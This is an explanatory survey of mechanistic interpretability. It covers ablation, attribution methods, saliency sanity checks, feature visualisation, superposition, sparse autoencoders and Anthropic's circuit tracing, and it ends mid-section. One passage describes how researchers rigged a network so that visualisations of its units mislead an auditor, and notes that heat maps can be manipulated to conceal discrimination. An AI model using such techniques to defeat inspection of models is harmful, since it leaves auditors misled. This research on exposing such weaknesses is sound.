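# Unfolding neural networks into understandable form: what it would take to explain how data produce outputs

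## What a neural network computes and what an explanation of it must answer

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. The input list may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. The output list may give a score for each animal the photograph could show, or a probability for each word that could come next. Engineers choose the layout of the arithmetic, but nobody writes the rules that connect inputs to outputs. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design that procedure, and that in almost all cases they don't understand the mechanisms it produces.

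The field of interpretability tries to supply the missing understanding. Much of it aims at unfolding, which means rewriting a network's processing as parts and steps a person can follow.

### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Engineers call this last step ReLU and write it as max(0, z), where z is the total. Some networks use smoother versions of it. The output is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input while the weights stay fixed.

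A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same numbers as input, and their activations become the input to the next layer. Without the zeroing step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this many times with more examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that the trained network has millions of weights.

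### How a transformer moves information between tokens

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information flows through a transformer in terms that many later researchers adopted. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the first term in a running sum called the residual stream. Every later layer computes something from the sum and adds the result back in.

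MLP layers and attention layers alternate. An MLP layer consists of ordinary neurons and works on each token separately. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which copy information from one token's residual stream into another's. At the end, an unembedding step turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to". That token's embedding contains no information about Mary, so attention heads have to bring the name there from earlier in the sentence.

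### A network small enough to explain in full

Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. Neuron A computes max(0, x − y), and neuron B computes max(0, y − x). The output is A + B. The six weights are 1 and −1 into A, −1 and 1 into B, and 1 from each neuron to the output.

| Input (x, y) | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 5) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

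How does this network turn data into outputs? The question turns out to be three questions.

The input (5, 3) gave 2 because A passed on the difference x − y while B stayed at zero. Raising x by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising y by 1 lowers it by 1. For this one input, "the output is x minus y" is a good explanation.

The rule that holds for all inputs is the absolute difference |x − y|. It can't be x − y, which would give −2 at (3, 5), where the network gives 2. Explaining how the network computes |x − y| requires both neurons, including the one that did nothing at (5, 3). Sharkey and colleagues assign these two questions, why a model made a particular decision and how it solves a general class of problems, to different strands of research.

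An explanation must cover why training on these examples produced these weights, which inspecting the network alone cannot show. If every training pair had x at least as large as y, B would output zero on all of them, and the training procedure does not adjust a ReLU neuron on examples where it outputs zero. A alone would fit such data perfectly. This suggests that B exists because of examples like (3, 5) with the answer 2. The direct check is to delete those examples, train again and compare, which takes little computation here but a prohibitive amount for a large model. Even then, the data do not determine every weight. Doubling the weights going into A and halving the weight coming out changes no output, and which of these equivalent settings training arrives at depends partly on the random start.

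Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) formalize a similar split in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They divide credit for one output among the input's features, the training examples, or the network's internal components, giving each a score. They argue that the three research communities use much the same techniques under different names. But the scores for components don't give the rule the network follows. At (5, 3), a sensible scoring correctly gives A all the credit and B none, but nobody could guess from those scores that the network computes the absolute difference.

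### Removing a part to see what changes

When the formula can't be read, the usual way to establish that A was responsible at (5, 3) is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part of the network, running it again, and seeing what happens to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the three common ways to overwrite an activation: set it to zero, set it to its average over some collection of inputs, or swap in the value it had on a different input. Here is what each does to the small network at (5, 3), where the untouched output is 2. The average is over (5, 3) and (3, 5), and the swapped value comes from (3, 5).

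| Replacement | Output with A ablated | Output with B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 3 |
| Swap | 0 | 4 |

B was inactive on this input, yet two of the three methods make it look important, even though the arithmetic in every cell is correct. The average and the swap give B a value it did not have at (5, 3), so they measure how B could affect the output, while zeroing B measures the effect it had on this input.

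Zero is not generally a neutral choice either. Wang and colleagues, who studied the early language model GPT-2 small, point out that later parts of a network may rely on a neuron's or head's average value as a fixed background, so zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the question. They got noisy results with zeros and switched to averages. They took the averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removed the information about who had appeared twice and kept the grammar.

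Redundancy causes a different problem, because it can make a component look useless when it isn't. Wang and colleagues had identified a group of heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated the whole group at once, the model's score on the task dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. Cirillo and colleagues warn that the result of an ablation can also depend on the data. Setting B to zero changes nothing at (5, 3) but reduces the output to zero at (3, 5).

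### What makes an answer good

People ask for at least five things from an explanation of a network, and it is easy to get some by giving up others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The small network does both subtractions and discards the negative result. An explanation that it "finds the larger number and subtracts the smaller" would be unfaithful, because no neuron holds the larger number. People could still find it convincing, since it predicts every output and describes how a person would do the task. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't detect this kind of error by inspecting the explanation, since anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need one.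 They worry about a judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend.

*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) reports experiments on language tasks in which explanations could do well on both faithfulness and plausibility, although researchers often assume that the two trade off. The standard for plausibility came from GPT-4 in the role of expert, so the results are weak evidence about human readers.

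A complete explanation includes every part of the network that contributes to the behaviour being explained. Neuron A completely explains the output for (5, 3), but it is only half of the explanation for all inputs. Wang and colleagues show that an explanation can reproduce a network's behaviour and still be incomplete. Their example is a network with two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which suffices. Someone who finds only one of them can reproduce everything the network does but has missed half of it. Their own account of GPT-2 small had this problem. The 26 attention heads it names reach 87 percent of the full model's score on the task by themselves. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove from both the 26-head circuit and the full model, they found sets for which the two scores differed by almost as much as the model's entire original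 score.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of an explanation's brevity: the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank two explanations differently. Intelligibility depends on the reader. "|x − y|" suits someone who knows school algebra, "how far apart the two numbers are" is better for a child, and an engineer who wants to edit the network may prefer the six weights.

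That leaves success in predicting behaviour on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this from accuracy on the observations that the explanation was built to fit. The distinction matters because a researcher who has only seen the small network's outputs for pairs with x at least as large as y will conclude that it computes "x minus y", which is right for all those pairs but wrong for (3, 5). Jacovi and Goldberg describe one way to test this, in which a person is given the input and the explanation, but not the model, and asked to predict the model's output.

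A different network computes 2 · max(0, x − y) − (x − y), using one ReLU neuron and a direct path from the inputs to the output. Its outputs match those of the original network everywhere, so "It computes the absolute difference" is brief, clear and perfectly predictive for both, but it omits everything that distinguishes them. At (5, 3), ablating the ReLU neuron in the new network changes the output to −2, while ablating A in the original changes it to 0. The short rule is enough for someone who only wants to forecast outputs, but someone who wants to repair the network needs the longer explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests of faithfulness assume that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning, and this pair of networks is a counterexample.

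Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a similar case from real research. Two teams working on the same algorithmic task explained the same model with mechanisms that contradict each other, though both explanations appeared valid.

### Why seeing every number is not enough

People often call neural networks black boxes, but Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box". He explains in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*: "We can see it, we just don’t know what it means yet." We can inspect every weight and activation. In one sense, the file of a network's weights is already a complete and perfectly faithful explanation of the network. A computer can even use it to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. But the file is too long, and no human reader can understand it.

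Lillicrap and Kording think this failure may be permanent for some networks. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody knows a comparably short set for Go, even though people have been writing instructional books about it for a very long time. If a network plays Go well because it has absorbed a vast number of small regularities, any description short enough to read will leave out most of what makes it good. They conclude that researchers would do better to study how networks learn than what they have learned. Writing in 2019, they allowed that a useful intermediate language might turn up one day. There have been partial successes since. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned addition on a clock face (where 9 plus 5 makes 2). Researchers worked out that it used Fourier transforms, which would be hard to guess from the way people add.

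The obvious place to look for such a language is in the neurons, and that works for the two-neuron network, but in larger networks a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle visual trait, they generated images that excite the neuron strongly, and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. If one such "polysemantic" neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between meanings, which no one can examine one at a time. Olah and colleagues hoped that "unfolding" the network might turn its polysemantic neurons into pure ones. Attention heads have the same problem,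 according to Sharkey and colleagues, and whole layers look too coarse to serve as units. Researchers still dispute why polysemantic neurons arise and how much of a barrier they are. The leading hypothesis for why they arise is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. Whatever the cause, polysemantic neurons make it uncertain how to divide a network into parts, and the rest of the explanation depends on that division.

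The proposals differ mostly in how they respond to that doubt. Input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, without interpreting the network's internals. Researchers can also train a second network to re-express the first one's activity (a sparse autoencoder) or one layer's computation (a transcoder), using a few features at a time from a long learned list. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original and that ideally each do one job. Some researchers keep the neurons as the units and try to interpret them directly, while others prefer to build or train networks whose parts are understandable from the start. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Finally, some researchers try to explain only as much of the network as a particular purpose requires.

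## Showing which inputs a network responds to

Input attribution scores only the input, pixel by pixel or word by word, so it avoids the problem of dividing the network into parts. For images, people usually draw the scores as a heat map, also called a saliency map.

The reasons for working this way are mostly practical. Some methods only need to run the network on altered inputs, so they work on any model. Others need the network's gradients, which standard deep learning software already computes. Neither kind requires first working out what individual neurons mean, and both address the specific prediction being examined. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that diagnoses patients from medical images. A doctor who can see which part of the image led to the prediction has a better chance of noticing the model's weaknesses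 and compensating for them.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare these methods to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained people's behaviour by stimulus and response and left out the mental processes in between. They still consider the methods necessary in fields such as healthcare, alongside research on a network's internals.

### Gradients and what they miss

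The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes as input xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. In the two-neuron network that computes |x − y|, the gradient at (5, 3) is 1 for x and −1 for y.

Gradients miss an input's contribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

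Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the input moves from 0 to 2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x a contribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well enough.

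The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method using axioms like this one because they couldn't think of an experiment that would show whether a poor result came from the attribution method, the network, or the unnatural images created by altering pixels. Another of their axioms requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output on every input. This is reasonable if the question is which inputs mattered, but it means that integrated gradients can't distinguish between two networks that compute |x − y| in different ways.

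### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. The idea is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when input i joins, and average that change over every possible order:

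φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. Most networks can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP averages the output over values that the missing inputs might have taken. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so practical versions use approximations. One of them, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the network's outputs on different subsets. It is a reweighted form of LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of one example.

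Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The scores and a constant must add up to the output, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes in a way that increases that input's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that their own method, integrated gradients, is the only one that satisfies a different list of conditions, and the two methods can give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

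The two-neuron network shows how far apart the methods can be. These are the scores at (5, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one:

| Method | Score for x | Score for y |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | −3 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley value of y is zero because y raises the output from 0 to 3 if it joins first and lowers it from 5 to 2 if it joins second, and these changes average to zero. The output still depends on y, as its gradient of −1 shows.

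### What the scores fail to predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of mistake is unavoidable in general. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

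No rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing whether the output rises or falls as one input increases slightly. For any score, two networks can receive that same score even though the output rises in one and falls in the other. The construction leaves the function unchanged near the input of interest and changes it further away, towards the baseline, until it produces the required score. The theorem requires a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary ReLU networks do.

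To check whether this result applies only in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on real data. They used five datasets of tabular records (credit applications, for example) and three of small images, trained ten networks on each, and took 20 test examples. They moved one input up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and measured how the output changed. Then they checked whether the scores predicted which direction would raise the output, and whether the input mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image test was harsh, because it evaluated individual pixels, while people read heat maps by region.

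Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, the question is whether a model is sensitive to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, roughly 20,000 runs of the model would detect over 90 percent of sensitive models with no false positives. This takes much more computation than a few hundred gradient calculations. Gradients remain reliable for the narrow question of how a sufficiently small change affects the output.

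### Heat maps from networks that have learned nothing

An older, much weaker test checks only whether a heat map depends on the network it supposedly explains. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step, they recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels to more than 95 percent accuracy, then compared the resulting heat maps with the originals.

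Gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, which gives crisp, attractive pictures, but these stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that traces outlines.

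Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores changed little. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the bird from evidence against it, lost all correlation with the originals almost at once. The outline persisted partly because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image remains visible regardless of what the network does.

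Defenders have replied that only particular methods fail. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradient calculation unmodified respond to random weights. It also noted that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map could change for reasons that have little to do with what the network had learned, and passing the test would be weaker evidence for a method than it seems. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), all the methods compared passed the test on a simple network with synthetic data.

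*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied this randomisation test to an image classifier designed to produce its own heat maps. It found low similarity between the maps before and after the weights were randomised, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. This conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

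### Splitting the network before drawing the map

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) offer a more ambitious repair. They rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks, f = g − h, with no negative weights in either. Both g and h are then monotone (raising an input never lowers the output) and convex (the graph never bends downwards). They do this by applying the identity max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b at every neuron.

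For the two-neuron network, this gives g = 2 · max(x, y) and h = x + y. At (5, 3) they are 10 and 8, and the difference is 2 as before. Neuron B, which outputs zero there, becomes 5 − 5, so the split version keeps numbers that the original discards. Zimmermann and Loho hope this will improve heat maps drawn from g and h. In deep networks, however, the two halves grow enormous because nothing cancels. They have to rescale the activations and subtract offsets from the gradients, so their maps no longer show the plain gradients of g and h.

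They report state-of-the-art results for two image classifiers. Some figures for one of them, VGG16, appear below. Localisation measures how much of the map falls on the object. Selectivity measures how fast the network's output drops as regions are removed, starting with the highest-scored. Pixel flipping is a related test that alters pixels in order of their scores.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping (higher is better) |
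|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 12 | 0.651 | 4.720 | 1.794 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 0.563 | 2.727 | 2.404 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.576 | 2.792 | 2.474 |
| Guided Backpropagation, layer 2 | 0.632 | 3.276 | 2.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.554 | 4.838 | 1.851 |
| Random map | 0.425 | 3.570 | 1.585 |

SplitCAM, the new method, scores best on localisation with one setting and on selectivity with another, while LayerCAM, an existing relative of GradCAM, scores best on pixel flipping. More troublingly, on selectivity a random map beats both integrated gradients and the SplitCAM setting that scored best on localisation. Guided Backpropagation, whose pictures changed little when the network's weights were randomised in a 2018 test, is among the best at localisation. A method that traces the outlines of objects will tend to score well on localisation whether or not it reflects the network,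 so the 2026 gains are hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues' doubt about testing attribution by experiment still seems justified.

### Pictures of what excites a neuron

Feature visualisation searches for an input that would excite a given neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a procedure that starts from an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeats the last two steps.

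An unrestricted search for images that strongly excite a neuron produces noise and fine repeating patterns that don't resemble anything in a photograph. Researchers therefore penalise fine detail, shift and rotate the image between steps, or restrict the search to realistic images. Stronger restrictions give more natural pictures but make it harder to tell which features came from the network and which from the restriction.

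An alternative to optimising an image is to search a collection of real images for those that excite the neuron most. Real images are more varied, and the search can also include images that excite the neuron less strongly. But things occur together in photographs, so it may be unclear which of them the neuron detects. Using both methods can help correct mistakes made with either one. One neuron's optimised image showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several different optimised images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron detects fur. The real images that excited it included one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

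Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that images optimised to excite a unit can be completely misleading about what it detects. They took a unit that detects feathers and a unit that detects donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images with 99.49 percent accuracy. Two further units act as gates. One passes on the feather signal when the input is a photograph, and the other passes on the donut signal when it isn't. A final unit adds the two signals. In practice this unit detects feathers, yet optimising an image to excite it produces a donut. The researchers did the same to the whole last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, and its accuracy fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. With a different technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without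 reducing the network's accuracy.

This requires someone to tamper with the network, so it matters mainly if a company wants to deceive an auditor. Heat maps can also be manipulated, including to conceal discrimination. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They reasoned that a good picture of "cat" should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the picture's activations were about as unlike those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is tolerable, since a picture can have unusual colours or textures and still be a cat, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

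Even at best, an optimised image shows only where a function reaches its maximum, and functions with the same maximum can differ everywhere else. For inputs between 0 and 1, the whole network, which computes |x − y|, and neuron A alone both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (0, 1) the network outputs 1 and A outputs 0. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, knowing the maximum and minimum doesn't guarantee that someone can predict even which of the two a new input's activation will be closer to. They recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with real examples, though people can manipulate those too.

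### Whether people predict better with these aids

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with user studies, in which its scores agreed better with human intuition than those of several competing methods. This is evidence that the scores are plausible, but it doesn't establish that they helped anyone predict what a model would do.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) directly tested whether feature visualisation helps people predict what excites a network. Participants saw optimised images or real photographs that strongly excite some part of an image classifier, then chose which of two new images would also excite it strongly. With optimised images they were right 82 ± 4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so these images carry information despite what Geirhos and colleagues later found. But participants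 were more accurate, faster and more confident with photographs. This advantage held for both experts and lay people and in most layers of the network. The study did not test the harder task of predicting the activation for an arbitrary image.

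## Splitting a network's activity into learned features

If a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a better picture of what excites it won't help much. Many researchers have concluded that neurons are the wrong units to interpret, so they train a second network to split the first one's activity into features, and interpret those instead.

Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when his colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, turned to language models in 2021, they found some neurons that stood for a single word or concept, but most were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". To explain this, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" in which every feature would have its own neuron. If so, the way to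 understand a network is to recover the larger one it simulates.

Sharkey and colleagues reach the same conclusion by elimination, having already ruled out neurons, attention heads and layers. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, can find patterns across many neurons, but no more patterns than there are neurons. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, finding them all requires a different method.

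### Three features in two dimensions

The activations of a layer with two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a plane. A feature can be treated as a direction on that plane. When the feature is present, the network adds an arrow in that direction, and the arrow is longer when the feature is stronger. Two features can lie at right angles without interfering with each other. Superposition is the idea that the network can store a third feature in the same two neurons.

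Place three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by multiplying each coordinate of the stored point by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adding the products. This calculation gives 1 for an arrow with itself and −1/2 for an arrow with either of the others.

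| Features present | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the other two readings are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the output is exactly right. When two are present, each reduces the other to half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and all three readings are zero.

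So the scheme works only if features rarely coincide. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle then has an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing p for the third has an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle's error is smaller whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01 it is about 65 times smaller, and at p = 0.5 it is more than twice as large. Most things a language model might represent, such as a particular bridge or chemical, are absent from almost every sentence, so p is plausibly far below 1/3 for real features.

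The triangle also shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. The second neuron's activation is the second coordinate, which is 0 for feature 1, about 0.87 for feature 2 and about −0.87 for feature 3. Someone studying that neuron alone would find that it responds to two unrelated features.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements on its own. Their small network compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstructs the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were usually present. When the features were sparse (rarely present), it began to store the others as well. A version without the ReLU never stored the extra features, however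 sparse they were.

With 20 features in five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and then in other shapes. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons among these shapes. The learned constant b helps too, because a negative value also removes small positive interference. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analyze part of this mathematically, giving upper and lower bounds on the error that are tight when the features are very sparse.

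All of this concerns networks whose features the researchers chose themselves. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. Some researchers think superposition is the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody has a list of a real network's features or their directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to estimate both from recorded activity.

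Researchers first run the original network on a large amount of text and save the activations h at one layer. The autoencoder's first layer, the encoder, turns each h into a much longer list:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

Each entry of z is a latent, a candidate feature, and its value is how strongly that feature is present. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations as a sum of directions, one per latent:

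ĥ = Dz + d

The columns of D are those directions. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active latent and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than neurons could copy h perfectly using meaningless directions. Researchers also have to stop the directions from growing, usually by fixing each at length 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by making z tiny and D huge.

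The result is a list of unnamed directions. To name them, researchers collect the passages that activate each latent most strongly and look for what the passages have in common. People can't do this by hand for millions of latents, so Anthropic has an AI system write the descriptions.

According to Amodei, the method found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Features found in this line of work include literal or figurative hedging and genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and 30 million is 3 percent of a billion.

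Researchers can also test a feature by amplifying it. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says about the bridge, but weaker evidence about its role in ordinary use, since the researchers amplified it well beyond the level normal text produces.

### From features to steps

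A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in the network, so by itself it doesn't show how features at one layer produce features at the next. A transcoder is a modified sparse autoencoder meant to show this. It has the same two layers and the same penalty, but it receives the input to an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. It approximates the layer with a few active latents, each of which detects a pattern in the input and adds a vector to the predicted output.

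*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, extends this to a whole language model. Each latent in its cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers to get a "replacement model", which they can trace on a single prompt.

To make the tracing work, the researchers fix the attention patterns (which tokens each head copies from) as they were in the original run. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was off, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output on this prompt. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each contribution becomes an arrow in a diagram called the attribution graph. The full graph is too big to read, so the researchers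 delete the weak arrows and group latents that seem to mean the same thing.

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can show that a head carried information from one word to another, but not why the head attended where it did.

### From Dallas to Austin

One of the published graphs is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completing a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, and the word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

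In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates a group of features related to Texas, and "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital city. Together, the two groups activate features that push the model towards "Austin", and they also raise the score of "Austin" directly. So the model seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A weaker arrow runs straight from "Dallas" to the Austin features, which suggests that the model has also partly memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

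A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, because the replacement could reach the same answer in a different way. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested it by changing activations in the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and put in California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain if the model had looked up Dallas in a memorised list, because the prompt still said Dallas.

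Simon Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights another finding from the same investigation, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

These are the cases that worked. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave insight they considered satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph leaves out most of what the model did on that prompt.

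### The part that features leave unexplained

The graphs have error terms because autoencoders don't rebuild the activations exactly, and the part they miss affects the network's output.

The standard test is to replace the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and run the rest of the network. Sharkey and colleagues report that with a 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power. In GPT-2 small, the substitution cut performance by 10 percent with an autoencoder trained on text from the specific task, and by 40 percent with one trained on general text.

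Researchers can predict much of the autoencoders' error from the original activations with a simple linear formula, so the autoencoders seem to be missing something systematic, not just random noise that people could reasonably ignore. An attribution graph can include the error as a separate item so that the totals add up, but nobody can say what that item means.

A larger dictionary reduces the error but takes more compute, and an autoencoder often has more parameters than the layer it describes. At the extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every example in the data would eliminate the error without explaining anything.

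### Cats, elephants and circles

Larger dictionaries cause another problem, called feature splitting. A small autoencoder might learn one feature for cats, while a larger one trained on the same activations learns separate features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons.

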